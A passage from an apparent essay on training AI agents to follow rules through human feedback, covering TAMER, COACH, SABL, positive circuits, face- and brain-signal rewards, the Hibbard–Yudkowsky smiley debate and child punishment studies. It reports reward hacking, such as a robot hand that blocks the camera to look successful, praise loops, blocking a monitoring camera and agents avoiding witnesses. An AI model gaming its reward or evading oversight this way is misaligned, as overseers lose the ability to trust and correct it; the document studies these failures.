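These arguments apply only to an agent that can represent the harmful action and eventually tries it. In the off-switch game, one of the robot's three moves is to bypass the human, and the proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. A simulated drone whose only actions are to turn, climb and fire at listed missile sites cannot attack a tower. Even if the simulation allowed that attack, the drone would have to carry it out before training could reinforce it. If the attack required a particular sequence of 10 moves, with 5 choices at each, a drone moving at random would find it about once in 10 million attempts.

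This is a good reason to doubt Hamilton's story as a prediction about a simple drone, but a weaker one for agents that do not search at random. A planning agent can work out that a tower carries the operator's orders without attacking one, and a language model may have read about it. In the programming experiment, both the ordinary and the MONA models tried the easy-test trick during training, though nobody had suggested it.

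Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether MONA works only by steering agents away from discovering exploits. They started an agent on the box-pushing grid with a policy that already used the exploit, always blocking the camera. MONA removed this behaviour in about as many training steps as it needed to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

Designers can also put dangerous actions out of the agent's reach. This is practical for a system that controls cooling in a data centre, where engineers can set limits on every valve. It is much harder for an agent with general use of a computer, which could stop a monitor from reporting by ending its program, filling its disk or changing a network setting.

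## Experiments with people who reward and punish on purpose

The penalties so far have been numbers that a designer chose in advance. When a person gives the feedback during training, it also depends on what that person is trying to tell the agent. Volunteers in experiments have trained robots and simulated animals with praise and scolding, and their feedback did not fit the assumptions of standard reinforcement learning. Several groups then designed learning methods to suit the way people train.

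### Three readings of one button press

Suppose the warehouse robot reaches the junction between the corridor and the forbidden aisle for the first time and takes the corridor. Its manager presses "good" once, which counts as +1. The method determines what the robot learns from the press.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A TAMER agent learns to predict how the trainer will respond to each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up later rewards, because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later effects before pressing. After a press worth h, the update is

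w ← w + α(h − w·x)x

where w is a list of weights, α is the step size, and x describes the recent actions, each multiplied by its *credit*. The credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action. People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, so in one task Knox and Stone spread the credit evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press.

If the robot acts every 0.2 seconds, two actions each get half the credit for the press: rolling up to the junction and then turning into the corridor. Suppose each action has its own weight, starting at zero, and α is 0.5. The prediction was 0 and the press was 1, so each weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The prediction is now higher for the corridor than for the aisle, so the robot will take the corridor next time. Rolling up to the junction got its credit by accident, and later presses can correct this.

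MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, which treats a press as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. The agent picks actions with certain probabilities, and a press worth f changes the parameters θ of its policy π by

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a|s)

The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely, so praise moves the policy in that direction and scolding moves it in the opposite one. Suppose the robot was equally likely to take either route, each route has one parameter, and α is 1. The press adds 0.5 to the corridor's parameter and subtracts 0.5 from the aisle's. After softmax, the robot has a 73% chance of taking the corridor. If the robot had already taken the corridor 90% of the time, the same press would have raised that only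 to 91.7%.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, treat a press as evidence about which action the trainer wants. Their method, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer stays silent with probability µ⁺ after an action that looks right and µ⁻ after one that looks wrong. The chance of each response is then:

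| Response | If the action is right | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − µ⁺) | ε(1 − µ⁺) |
| Scolding | ε(1 − µ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − µ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)µ⁺ + εµ⁻ | εµ⁺ + (1 − ε)µ⁻ |

With ε at 0.2 and µ⁺ at 0.1, the probability of praise is 0.72 if the corridor is right and 0.18 if it is wrong. After receiving praise, a robot that started with even odds is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 80% confident that the corridor is right.

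Silence can be just as informative. If the manager praises good moves but usually ignores bad ones (µ⁻ = 0.9), silence follows a right action with probability 0.26 and a wrong one with probability 0.74. The next table shows the result of each response to the robot's first trip down the corridor.

| Manager's response | TAMER: predicted reward for the corridor | COACH: chance of taking it again | SABL: confidence that it is right |
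|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 0.25 | 73% | 80% |
| Silence from a manager who mostly praises | 0 | 50% | 26% |
| Silence from a manager who usually does both | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Silence from a manager who mostly scolds | 0 | 50% | 74% |
| "Bad" | −0.25 | 27% | 20% |

This difference matters for teaching rules because an unnoticed violation is also followed by silence. SABL assumes that the trainer saw the action. If the manager mostly scolds and the robot crosses the aisle unseen, SABL counts the silence as approval and raises the robot's confidence in crossing from 50% to 74%. TAMER skips the update whenever the trainer presses nothing, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention, so an unseen crossing doesn't weaken the robot's aversion to the aisle. The predictor in Byrnes's proposal similarly stops learning when nobody is present.

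### What trainers do with the button

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie used ordinary Q-learning. The trainers used the mouse to send messages between −1 and +1, and could click on an object to show what a message was about. Although the instructions described the messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 trainers praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up.

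Q-learning cannot use such a hint because it credits the praise to whatever Sophie has just done, such as turning toward the shelf. With this study's learning rate of 0.3, full praise raises an action's value from zero to 0.3.

On average, about 70% of a trainer's messages were positive. Most trainers gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was doing little right. Several said they expected praise to work better, and Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have stopped scolding because Sophie seemed to ignore it. If each message had counted as +1 or −1, the average would have been about +0.4, so an agent trying to maximise its total would gain from prolonging the lesson.

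People differ in how they use reward and punishment. Loftin and colleagues counted 125 people who mostly praised correct actions and ignored wrong ones, 93 who usually responded to both, 6 who mostly punished and 3 who rarely responded at all. Their volunteers taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. In the first study, the dog learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, against 17% and 19% with two methods that treated button presses as numerical rewards to maximise.

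SABL was designed on the assumption that trainers respond to nearly every action, and it did worse in a second study with more amateur dog trainers, who tended to withhold feedback. An extended version, I-SABL, infers a trainer's habits from how they respond to actions that earlier feedback has shown to be right or wrong. If the trainer usually praises the right ones and ignores the wrong ones, silence after another action probably means it was wrong. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL.

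People also adjust their standards to the learner's past behavior. In an online study by MacGlashan and colleagues, participants trained a virtual dog, whose moves the researchers had scripted, to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. In the first two runs, some dogs cut across the green, some took a needlessly long legal route, and some took the shortest legal route. In the third run, every dog took the long route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the dog cut across the green gave its first step an average of +9.8, those who had already seen the long route gave −18.3, and those who had seen the shortest legal route gave −10.8.

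TAMER has trouble with this because it tries to learn one fixed judgement of each action. MacGlashan and colleagues model the feedback with the *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the return the agent can expect if it continues as usual. Suppose the warehouse had a third route, a legal 20-step detour worth 50 − 20 = 30 points. For a robot that usually gets caught in the aisle and earns 16, the detour has an advantage of 14 and deserves praise. For a robot that usually takes the corridor and earns 38, its advantage is −8. Once the robot always takes the corridor, the corridor's own advantage is zero, so praise for it should fade.

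The fit is imperfect, because people scolded a dog that repeated its usual long route even though doing so has an advantage of zero. They may have been judging the dog against the progress they expected as well as its past behaviour.

Thomaz and colleagues found that trainers gave more feedback as the lesson went on. Their interviews suggest that trainers responded more once they noticed Sophie improving. Sophie was also still making mistakes, so trainers had more to correct than with a dog that already knew the way.

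### Positive circuits

An agent that tries to maximize its total future praise may find a loop of actions that keeps earning praise without finishing the task. Knox and Stone later called such a loop a *positive circuit*. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether ordinary people create these circuits. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are garden. People had to teach the dog to reach the house without entering the garden.

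Suppose the owner praises each correct step (+0.5), scolds each step onto a garden tile (−0.5), praises the dog for leaving the garden (+0.5), and gives it treats for entering the house (+1). The direct route earns 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. But the dog can also go up, up, right, down, down and left, which brings it back to the start with

0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +1

One lap before going home brings the total to 3.5, and ten laps bring it to 12.5. If lessons have no time limit and later rewards count in full, the dog should never go home.

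If a dog discounts later rewards, its discount factor γ determines whether it will circle. The table compares the dog's two options on the tile next to the house.

| γ | Enter the house now | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 16.0 |

TAMER corresponds to the first row, so it avoids the loop. But agents that look only moderately far ahead can get stuck in a smaller loop. If the owner ignores backward steps instead of scolding them, the dog can pace between the last two path tiles and earn 0.5 on every second step. At a γ of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.4, which is more than the treats in the house.

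The owner could double the penalty for each garden step, which would cancel the gain from a lap, or stop praising steps the dog has already learned. Designers make the same mistake. For example, the boat race in Çağatan and Zhao's experiment rewarded their models for moving back and forth over one arrow tile.

Short-sightedness also has a drawback. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) cites a later paper by Knox and Stone for the point that it prevents useful generalisation to future actions. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes a version of TAMER that adds up predicted human reward, which makes positive circuits possible again.

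### Reward and punishment as messages

In the first garden-path experiment, 39 people each responded to 24 single moves by 24 different dogs, using a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats. For 36 of them, the responses added up to a net reward for the six-step lap, with an average of +1.20. The participants probably believed that dogs think that far ahead, since 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

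Ho and colleagues conclude that people were using the slider to tell the dog whether each action was right, and were not designing a set of incentives. A reward-maximising learner treats the feedback as its reward and learns Q-values from it. An "action-signaling" learner instead asks which policy π* the teacher has in mind:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

The formula multiplies together the probabilities of all the teacher's responses so far, assuming that π* is what the teacher wants. SABL does the same. Extra praise makes SABL more certain of the right action but doesn't encourage it to repeat a loop of actions to get more praise.

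Fifteen of the 39 people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as an action-signaling learner would expect. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Most of them had mentioned the house when describing the task, so they understood the task. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first and to go home later. These people were approving what the rule permits. This is a natural way to teach a rule, but it also creates the easiest loop to exploit, because the dog can keep earning praise by walking up and down the path.

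In a second experiment, Ho and colleagues tested whether people would remove the loops once they got to know a dog. When 37 people trained one dog for eight simulated days while it appeared to improve, the average reward for a lap on the last day was smaller but still positive, at +0.67. When another 41 people trained a dog that behaved perfectly for seven straight days, the average fell to +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. The researchers tested only this one loop.

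The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used simulated dogs or a simulated child that really learned from the feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and two inferred the policy the teacher intended. People taught the whole route far more reliably to the inferring learners than to the reward maximisers. The reward maximisers often stayed outside the house and collected praise, and learners that planned ahead tended to be harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error. People kept giving the praise that the reward maximisers were exploiting, and in one experiment they gave slightly more of it to the learners that planned ahead.

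A simulated trainer taught all six algorithms the task by giving a large reward at the house and punishing garden steps and backward steps, so the task was not too hard for the reward maximisers. The failures came from pairing a learner that adds up rewards with a person who uses rewards to comment on its actions.

There is similar evidence about punishment between people. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that carries a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. This finding is about expectations, so studies of children and adults under real punishment are a better test of whether the message is enough.

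### A rule with no temptation

The reward maximisers learned the rule "Stay out of the garden" fairly well. In the first interactive experiment, the share of time learners spent on the path did not differ detectably between the six algorithms. Positive circuits mainly disrupted the errand, because the learners stayed on the path but did not go home.

However, the dog could gain nothing by entering the garden except the praise that a badly designed lesson gave it for leaving. There was no bone to dig up and no short cut to take, and the trainer saw every step. The experiments therefore cannot distinguish between the three policies that the warehouse robot might learn. They do show something about the signal that the robot would learn from, which is that a person's presses do not have the fixed values that the deterrence calculations require.

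Treating presses as messages would not determine what the robot does off camera either. One of the inferring learners began by giving equal probability to all 2,592 combinations of moves on the eight tiles outside the house, so feedback on one tile gave it no information about the others. If the robot started the same way and treated "aisle entrance, camera on" and "aisle entrance, camera off" as two separate tiles, then after a hundred scoldings at the first it would still consider every move at the second equally likely to be what the manager wants. To learn the rule, it would have to assume from the start that the manager's wishes do not depend on the camera.

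Assumptions that help a learner generalize can also mislead it. The other inferring learner assumed that each tile was good, bad or neutral in itself, which left only 398 possible policies. People had less success teaching it the full route, because at first it took praise on the path to mean that the path tiles were the goal.

### What later work kept

Knox and Stone had nine people train TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. It reached that level faster than any earlier program they found, although others eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), which used a neural network, nine people each trained an agent to play a bowling video game. After 15 minutes, every agent had matched or beaten its trainer's score.

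MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones. One of the researchers did the training, so this was a demonstration rather than a fair comparison, but it exposed a flaw in TAMER. Under TAMER, the robot received many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then a single reward for staying still again, and it drove away. If the early presses had taught it to expect 4 for staying and 2 for moving, a single press worth 1 might lower the estimate for staying to 1.6, below the estimate for moving. COACH avoids this problem because any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

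RLHF kept TAMER's main idea, a learned model that predicts a person's judgement and then stands in for that person. But people now usually compare two answers, and the formula for fitting the reward model uses only the difference between their scores. A rater who becomes stricter over time therefore causes less trouble, as long as they still prefer the same answer. Methods that score each attempt against others by the same model also keep COACH's premise. However, if every attempt in a group breaks a rule and loses the same number of points, the comparison cancels the penalty and training gets no signal from it.

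Like TAMER, Google DeepMind's short-sighted training method MONA leaves it to the overseer to judge the future and trains the agent only to earn the overseer's approval. Other researchers combined human approval with the task's own reward. One such system, described in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), trains a TAMER agent and an ordinary reward-maximising agent in parallel and averages their policies. In the warehouse, the short cut would still be worth 8 points more to the second agent whenever nobody was watching. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system that builds on TAMER but takes its signal from the trainer's face instead of a button.

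## Experiments with faces, brain signals and other sensors

Pressing a button to give feedback takes attention, so a worker busy packing parcels will soon stop doing it, but will still wince when the warehouse robot rolls too close. Researchers have tried to train agents on such involuntary reactions, usually in three steps. First, a camera or electrodes record the person. Then a program called a decoder converts the recording into a score, such as the probability that the person has just seen a mistake. Finally, the learning algorithm uses the score as a reward, or as evidence about what the reward should be.

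The decoder has to learn from labeled recordings. Researchers can't directly observe what a person felt at a given moment, so they usually label each recording by whether they consider the agent's action good or bad. The decoder then learns which reactions accompany actions the researchers consider bad, which may differ from the actions the person disapproved of.

### Reading faces

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people, mostly computer science students, as they watched a simulated taxi called Robotaxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Each point was worth a dollar to the person watching. Everyone started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions, and exchanged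 the remaining chips for a gift card. In the instructions, the researchers said they would record participants' reactions "for research purposes" and did not ask anyone to teach the taxi.

The taxi did not learn during these sessions. It switched at random between driving toward passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so everyone saw it do both well and badly.

Six of the researchers first tested whether people could read the reactions. Each watched a recording of every participant next to a replay in which coloured masks hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object by how much they seemed to be worth. The score was Kendall's rank correlation, which for three objects is

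τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 3

Random guessing averages zero. The six judges averaged 0.209, or about 60% of pairs in the right order, and one scored below zero. The best judge scored 0.569, or about 78% of pairs, and was the only one reliably better than chance after a correction for running six tests.

Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to do the same job. Existing software measured head movements and facial muscle activity, and the network used these measurements to give a probability for each of the three rewards. The network received no information about the taxi, so that it could also work on other tasks. On sessions held back from training, its rankings were significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024).

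A single reaction is weak evidence, but an agent can combine evidence from many reactions. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to three objects, and an agent can begin by treating them as equally likely. Suppose the taxi hits a red object and the network gives the watcher's reaction a 60% chance of meaning +6 and a 20% chance of meaning each of the two losses. The probability that red objects are the passengers then rises from 33% to 60%. The taxi in the live test updated its probabilities this way and followed the best policy for the most likely assignment.

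Ten new people took part in that test. In nine of the ten sessions the taxi did better than a random policy, and in seven it ended up favouring an assignment that led to the best behaviour. The pandemic had closed the laboratory, so the researchers recruited friends and ran the sessions at home, without payment or a practice drive. They suspect both omissions worsened the results.

Fourteen of the original participants had also watched a robot arm sort rubbish, earning $2 for each can it recycled and losing $1 for anything else it put in the bin. Cui and colleagues adapted the taxi network to score each of eight arm movements by how positive the faces looked. When the scores were averaged over everyone, the resulting ranking of the movements had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking. This shows some transfer to a new task, but the faces belonged to people whose reactions had helped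 to train the network. The live test used new faces but the old task, so neither test combined new faces with a new task.

The network could recognise reactions to gains and losses, but the researchers failed to train one that recognised reactions to the quality of a decision. They tried to predict from faces whether each move was the best one available, and how much better or worse it was than the taxi's usual behaviour. These networks memorised their training examples and did no better on new ones than guessing the same answer every time. One likely cause is that neighbouring moments look almost the same on film, even when a good decision is followed by a bad one.

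### Brain responses to a mistake

When people see something go wrong, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an *error-related potential*. It is involuntary, and it needs no visible expression, so it could also work for people who cannot easily move or speak. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned it into a reward with the formula

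r = 1 − p

where p is the decoded probability that the person perceived an error. The training algorithm multiplied this by a weight and added it to the task's own reward.

The agent was a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and place it at a goal without touching a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or a piece of bread. A *sparse* reward gave points only for success and deducted points for collisions. A *dense* reward also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path, which the designers had to specify. The third reward used the brain signal instead. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded in each third of training.

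| Reward | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Sparse plus brain signal | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Dense | 6% | 25% | 54% |

Kim and colleagues call the brain signal comparable to the dense reward. It was still 15 points behind late in training, though results varied widely between runs.

The researchers trained the simulated arm by replaying brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier experiment and never saw the arm. For the replays to be informative, something other than these people had to decide which of the arm's movements should trigger a recording of an error, and the description of the method does not explain how this worked. The result is therefore good evidence that an arm can learn from a signal as noisy as a brain recording, but weaker evidence that people's reactions to this arm would have taught it the same thing.

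The decoder was correct about 70% to 90% of the time for most people. That can be enough, as the warehouse robot example shows. Suppose a decoder reads a worker's response to every trip and is wrong 20% of the time, whichever route the robot took. If the robot crosses the forbidden aisle on 5 trips in 100, the decoder correctly flags 4 of them but also flags 19 of the 95 lawful trips, so most penalties are undeserved. But a crossing still receives 80% of the penalty on average, and a lawful trip only 20%. The corridor is therefore the better route if the penalty is above 8/0.6, or about 13.3 points, compared with 8 for a perfect decoder. Averaging over many trips removes random errors, but it doesn't help if the decoder always misses the same kind of crossing.

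The formula never gives a negative reward, so an arm that stands still and looks harmless can collect reward at every step. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, replaced it with 0.5 − p, where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability of an error. This reward is zero when an error is as likely as not and negative when an error is more likely. They also varied the weight on the signal and trained for longer.

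| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

At the highest weight, the arm succeeded least often and had the fewest collisions. The researchers think a strong, noisy signal made it overcautious, and suggest this could be useful where safety matters more than speed. The collision counts are only weak evidence of caution. Their standard deviations range from about 9 to 16, far more than the differences between conditions, and three of the five weights produced more collisions than no brain signal at all. An arm that barely moves would also look cautious, and 0.5 − p still rewards it whenever p is below one half.

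### Two studies from 2026

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain with light instead of electrodes. These changes are slower than the brain's electrical signals. The recordings came from 21 people who had either watched a simulated robot move a cube or steered the robot themselves. When people watched, the robot was designed to make a poor move about half the time.

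The study compared several uses for the decoded signal. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference. Adding it to the robot's Q-values, its estimates of each action's long-run value, clearly improved learning. Using it to choose which experiences to replay helped a little. Santaniello and colleagues think adding it to the Q-values worked best because they influence the policy most directly. The result also fits the premise of TAMER, the button-training method, that a person's reaction already accounts for an action's later effects.

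The baseline robot learned from the same recorded movements without the brain signal, which made this a stricter test than a comparison with an arm that almost never succeeds. The advantage of the robot that used the signal shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, so the signal itself seems to have produced it. Introducing the recordings brought no improvement once the robot succeeded more than about 20% of the time.

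*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used predicted brain responses to train a self-driving program, so no person had to take part in that training. The researchers first recorded drivers' brain signals in a virtual-reality simulator while the car in front braked without warning. They excluded 12 of the 32 volunteers, who had motion sickness or did not engage with the driving. They used data from the other 20 to train a network to predict whether a road scene would provoke a strong brain response. The self-driving program then lost reward in scenes where the predicted chance of a strong response was high, as well as for collisions and idling. The researchers report that this made the program better at avoiding collisions.

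The brain response used to set the penalty peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after something surprising. A driver shows it when somebody else brakes, so it does not mean that the driver disapproves. The penalty also depends only on the scene, not on what the car does in it. The program therefore learns to avoid situations that startle drivers, which is useful on a road but is different from learning which actions people disapprove of.

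### Delay, ambiguity and habit

Facial reactions are slower than button presses, and their timing varies more. Cui and colleagues found that reactions tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event, when people saw it coming, to 3.6 seconds after it. A warehouse robot that acts five times a second makes 32 moves in that 6.4-second window, and a worker's grimace could be a reaction to any of them. Santaniello and colleagues worked around the problem by giving their decoder four seconds of recording at once, and they list a proper treatment of the delay as future work.

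The people watching the taxi smiled often, but their smiles had no strong connection with gains or losses. People also smile when they are frustrated or amused, yet several earlier systems had counted every smile as praise. Frowns and nods were more informative. But the reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked much alike, so a face might show that somebody minds a violation without showing how much. A designer who needs a penalty large enough to outweigh a temptation would have to determine its size some other way.

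The network generally did badly on the same participants whose faces the human judges had found hard to read, which suggests that some people are less expressive. A robot that learned from a mixed group of workers might respond mostly to the more expressive ones. Cui and colleagues also warn that someone who knows how the system works could manipulate it by pulling faces.

Brain signals avoid some of this, but they depend partly on surprise. The surprise response is usually larger for rare and unexpected events, and error-related potentials also appear when a robot does something the observer did not expect. If the robot cut through the aisle every day, the workers might stop being surprised, and the penalty would fade although the rule had not changed. None of these studies ran long enough with a robot that broke the rules to measure this effect.

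### A hand in front of the camera

Every method so far rewards the agent based on a measurement of a person, and an agent can sometimes change the measurement without doing what the person wanted. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known example from the system that learned a backflip from people's choices between pairs of video clips. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it.

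The people in this case gave deliberate judgements, but they saw only a flat image from one camera and could not judge depth. They would have recognised a failed grasp from the side. Clips in which the hand covered the object looked like successes, so people preferred them, and training made that movement more common. The robot did not need any idea of a camera or a viewer for this to happen. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

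The fix worked because somebody noticed the error and it was easy to correct. Such errors would be harder to notice with involuntary reactions. A person choosing between clips can stop and look again, whereas a brain response half a second after the event reflects what the person believed at that instant.

### Machines rewarded for human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed using involuntary reactions on a much larger scale. He argued that laws could not control machines far more intelligent than people, because laws are ambiguous and such a machine would be like a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He thought the machines should have emotions instead. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language.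 They would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more capable machines, which would find human happiness rewarding and human unhappiness punishing.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might benefit from the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft book chapter that used the proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, which tiny pictures would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the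 objection contradicts itself, because it requires a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a face.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied that intelligence would not help, because the machine has no reason to check its reward against what the programmers meant. While the machine is weak, it cannot make microscopic faces, so nobody labels one "not a smile". Once it can make them, an enormous number of tiny smiles outweigh the programmers' frowns.

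Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* illustrates the point with two sets of pictures. The first contains three smiles, labelled positive, and eight pictures of frowns, cats and vehicles, labelled negative. The second contains 11 unlabelled pictures, two of which show molecular smiley faces. There are 2¹¹ (2,048) ways to label the second set, all consistent with the first. The labelling a program chooses depends on how it generalises. People find the right answer obvious because they know what they want the category for, and that knowledge is not in the pictures.

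Hibbard has the stronger argument about the literal example. A recogniser trained on a wide variety of images, including drawings, could very probably reject a molecular cartoon. But its accuracy on pictures that people have labelled cannot guarantee how it will treat things nobody has thought of. The robot hand found such a case with almost no intelligence, and a powerful machine would have a reason to search for them.

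Yudkowsky's second objection is that even a machine that recognised human smiles without error could fix people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard had by then revised his proposal so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like and be rewarded when people agreed that it had recognised happiness correctly. Yudkowsky answered that this machine would mass-produce whatever it classed as people agreeing.

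In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) eventually withdrew the idea for a related reason. The machine would get more reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face argument wrong, but called it moot.

### Rules or task skill

In most of these experiments, an agent learned to do a task, and rules came in only as penalties. In Robotaxi, the agent loses 1 point for hitting a roadblock and gains 6 for reaching a passenger. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Cui and colleagues used, driving through a roadblock to a passenger on the next square is worth −1 + 0.95 × 6 = 4.7, while a clear route that takes six moves is worth 0.95⁵ × 6, or about 4.6. The best policy therefore hits the roadblock when the clear route is long enough, which a rule against hitting roadblocks would forbid.

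Paying the watchers also made their facial expressions depend on the taxi's earnings. Someone who has just lost $5 may frown at the loss and not at the driving. The same person might have nodded if the taxi had earned $6 by speeding past a school. The warehouse manager who sees only delivery times likewise reacts to the result and not to how it was achieved.

The robot arm task came closer to involving a rule, because people prefer a robot to keep its distance from objects even when the direct path is shorter. But the researchers measured success, path length and collisions, and the task reward already penalised collisions. They did not test whether the arm would keep its distance if the brain signal were removed and passing close to an object earned more reward.

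Some writers on machine ethics want to go further and teach machines social norms through disapproval. A machine would learn which actions provoke anger or disgust and avoid those actions even when its task called for them, much as children learn manners before they can explain them. This approach emphasizes conduct rather than happiness, which was Hibbard's focus. It requires a decoder that can distinguish disapproval of an action from bad temper or disappointment, which the taxi network could not do. The machine would also learn whatever prejudices people express.

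A machine that avoids disapproval also has a reason to avoid witnesses, and the scoring formula can make this worse. Suppose the warehouse robot crosses the aisle while the only worker is looking the other way. The worker's brain shows no sign of an error, so p might be 0.1. The reward for crossing is then 0.9 under 1 − p, or 0.4 under 0.5 − p. Both formulas count no reaction as praise, whereas TAMER would have learned nothing from it. A designer could skip the update whenever an eye-tracker shows that the worker isn't watching. Zhuang and colleagues did something similar when they discarded recordings of drivers who were not looking at the car in front. In the warehouse, skipping the update would stop the brain signal from rewarding unseen crossings, but the robot would still gain the 8 points saved by the short cut.

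## Studies of children and adults under punishment

People also face penalties that depend on somebody noticing. Psychologists have run experiments on punishment since at least 1944, when W. K. Estes published an early one. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) summarises the findings on which the large literature since then agrees. Punishing a behaviour makes it less frequent, but the behaviour typically returns when the punishment ends. Punishment works best when it is certain and immediate. Whether the change lasts depends on several factors, including the punishment's severity. A constant punishment also tends to lose its effect over time because the recipient adapts to it.

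The return of the behaviour is consistent with Byrnes's argument that punishment leaves the underlying desire intact. His example is a prisoner who keeps trying to escape. Experiments with young children have tested whether prohibiting a behaviour can also weaken the desire for it.

### A forbidden toy

Aronson and Carlsmith (1963), in *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, predicted that children would be more likely to devalue a forbidden toy after a mild threat than after a severe one. They based this on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting ideas and try to reconcile them. A child who likes a toy but isn't playing with it has two such ideas. A severe threat is reason enough not to play. A mild threat is a weaker reason, so the child may resolve the conflict by deciding that the toy is not so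 good.

The 22 children, all about four years old, attended the Harvard Preschool. An experimenter showed each child five toys and asked which toy in each of the ten possible pairs the child would rather play with. He then put the second-favourite toy on a table, told the child not to play with it, and left the room for ten minutes. In the mild condition he said that he would be annoyed if the child played with it. In the severe condition he said that he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was "just a baby". When he returned, he asked the child to compare the toys again. Every child went through both conditions, about 45 days apart and in random order.

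No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, though one or two touched it. The threats had different effects on how much the children liked the toy.

| When the children ranked the toys | Liked the toy more | No change | Liked it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the mild threat (22 children) | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Just after the severe threat (22) | 14 | 8 | 0 |
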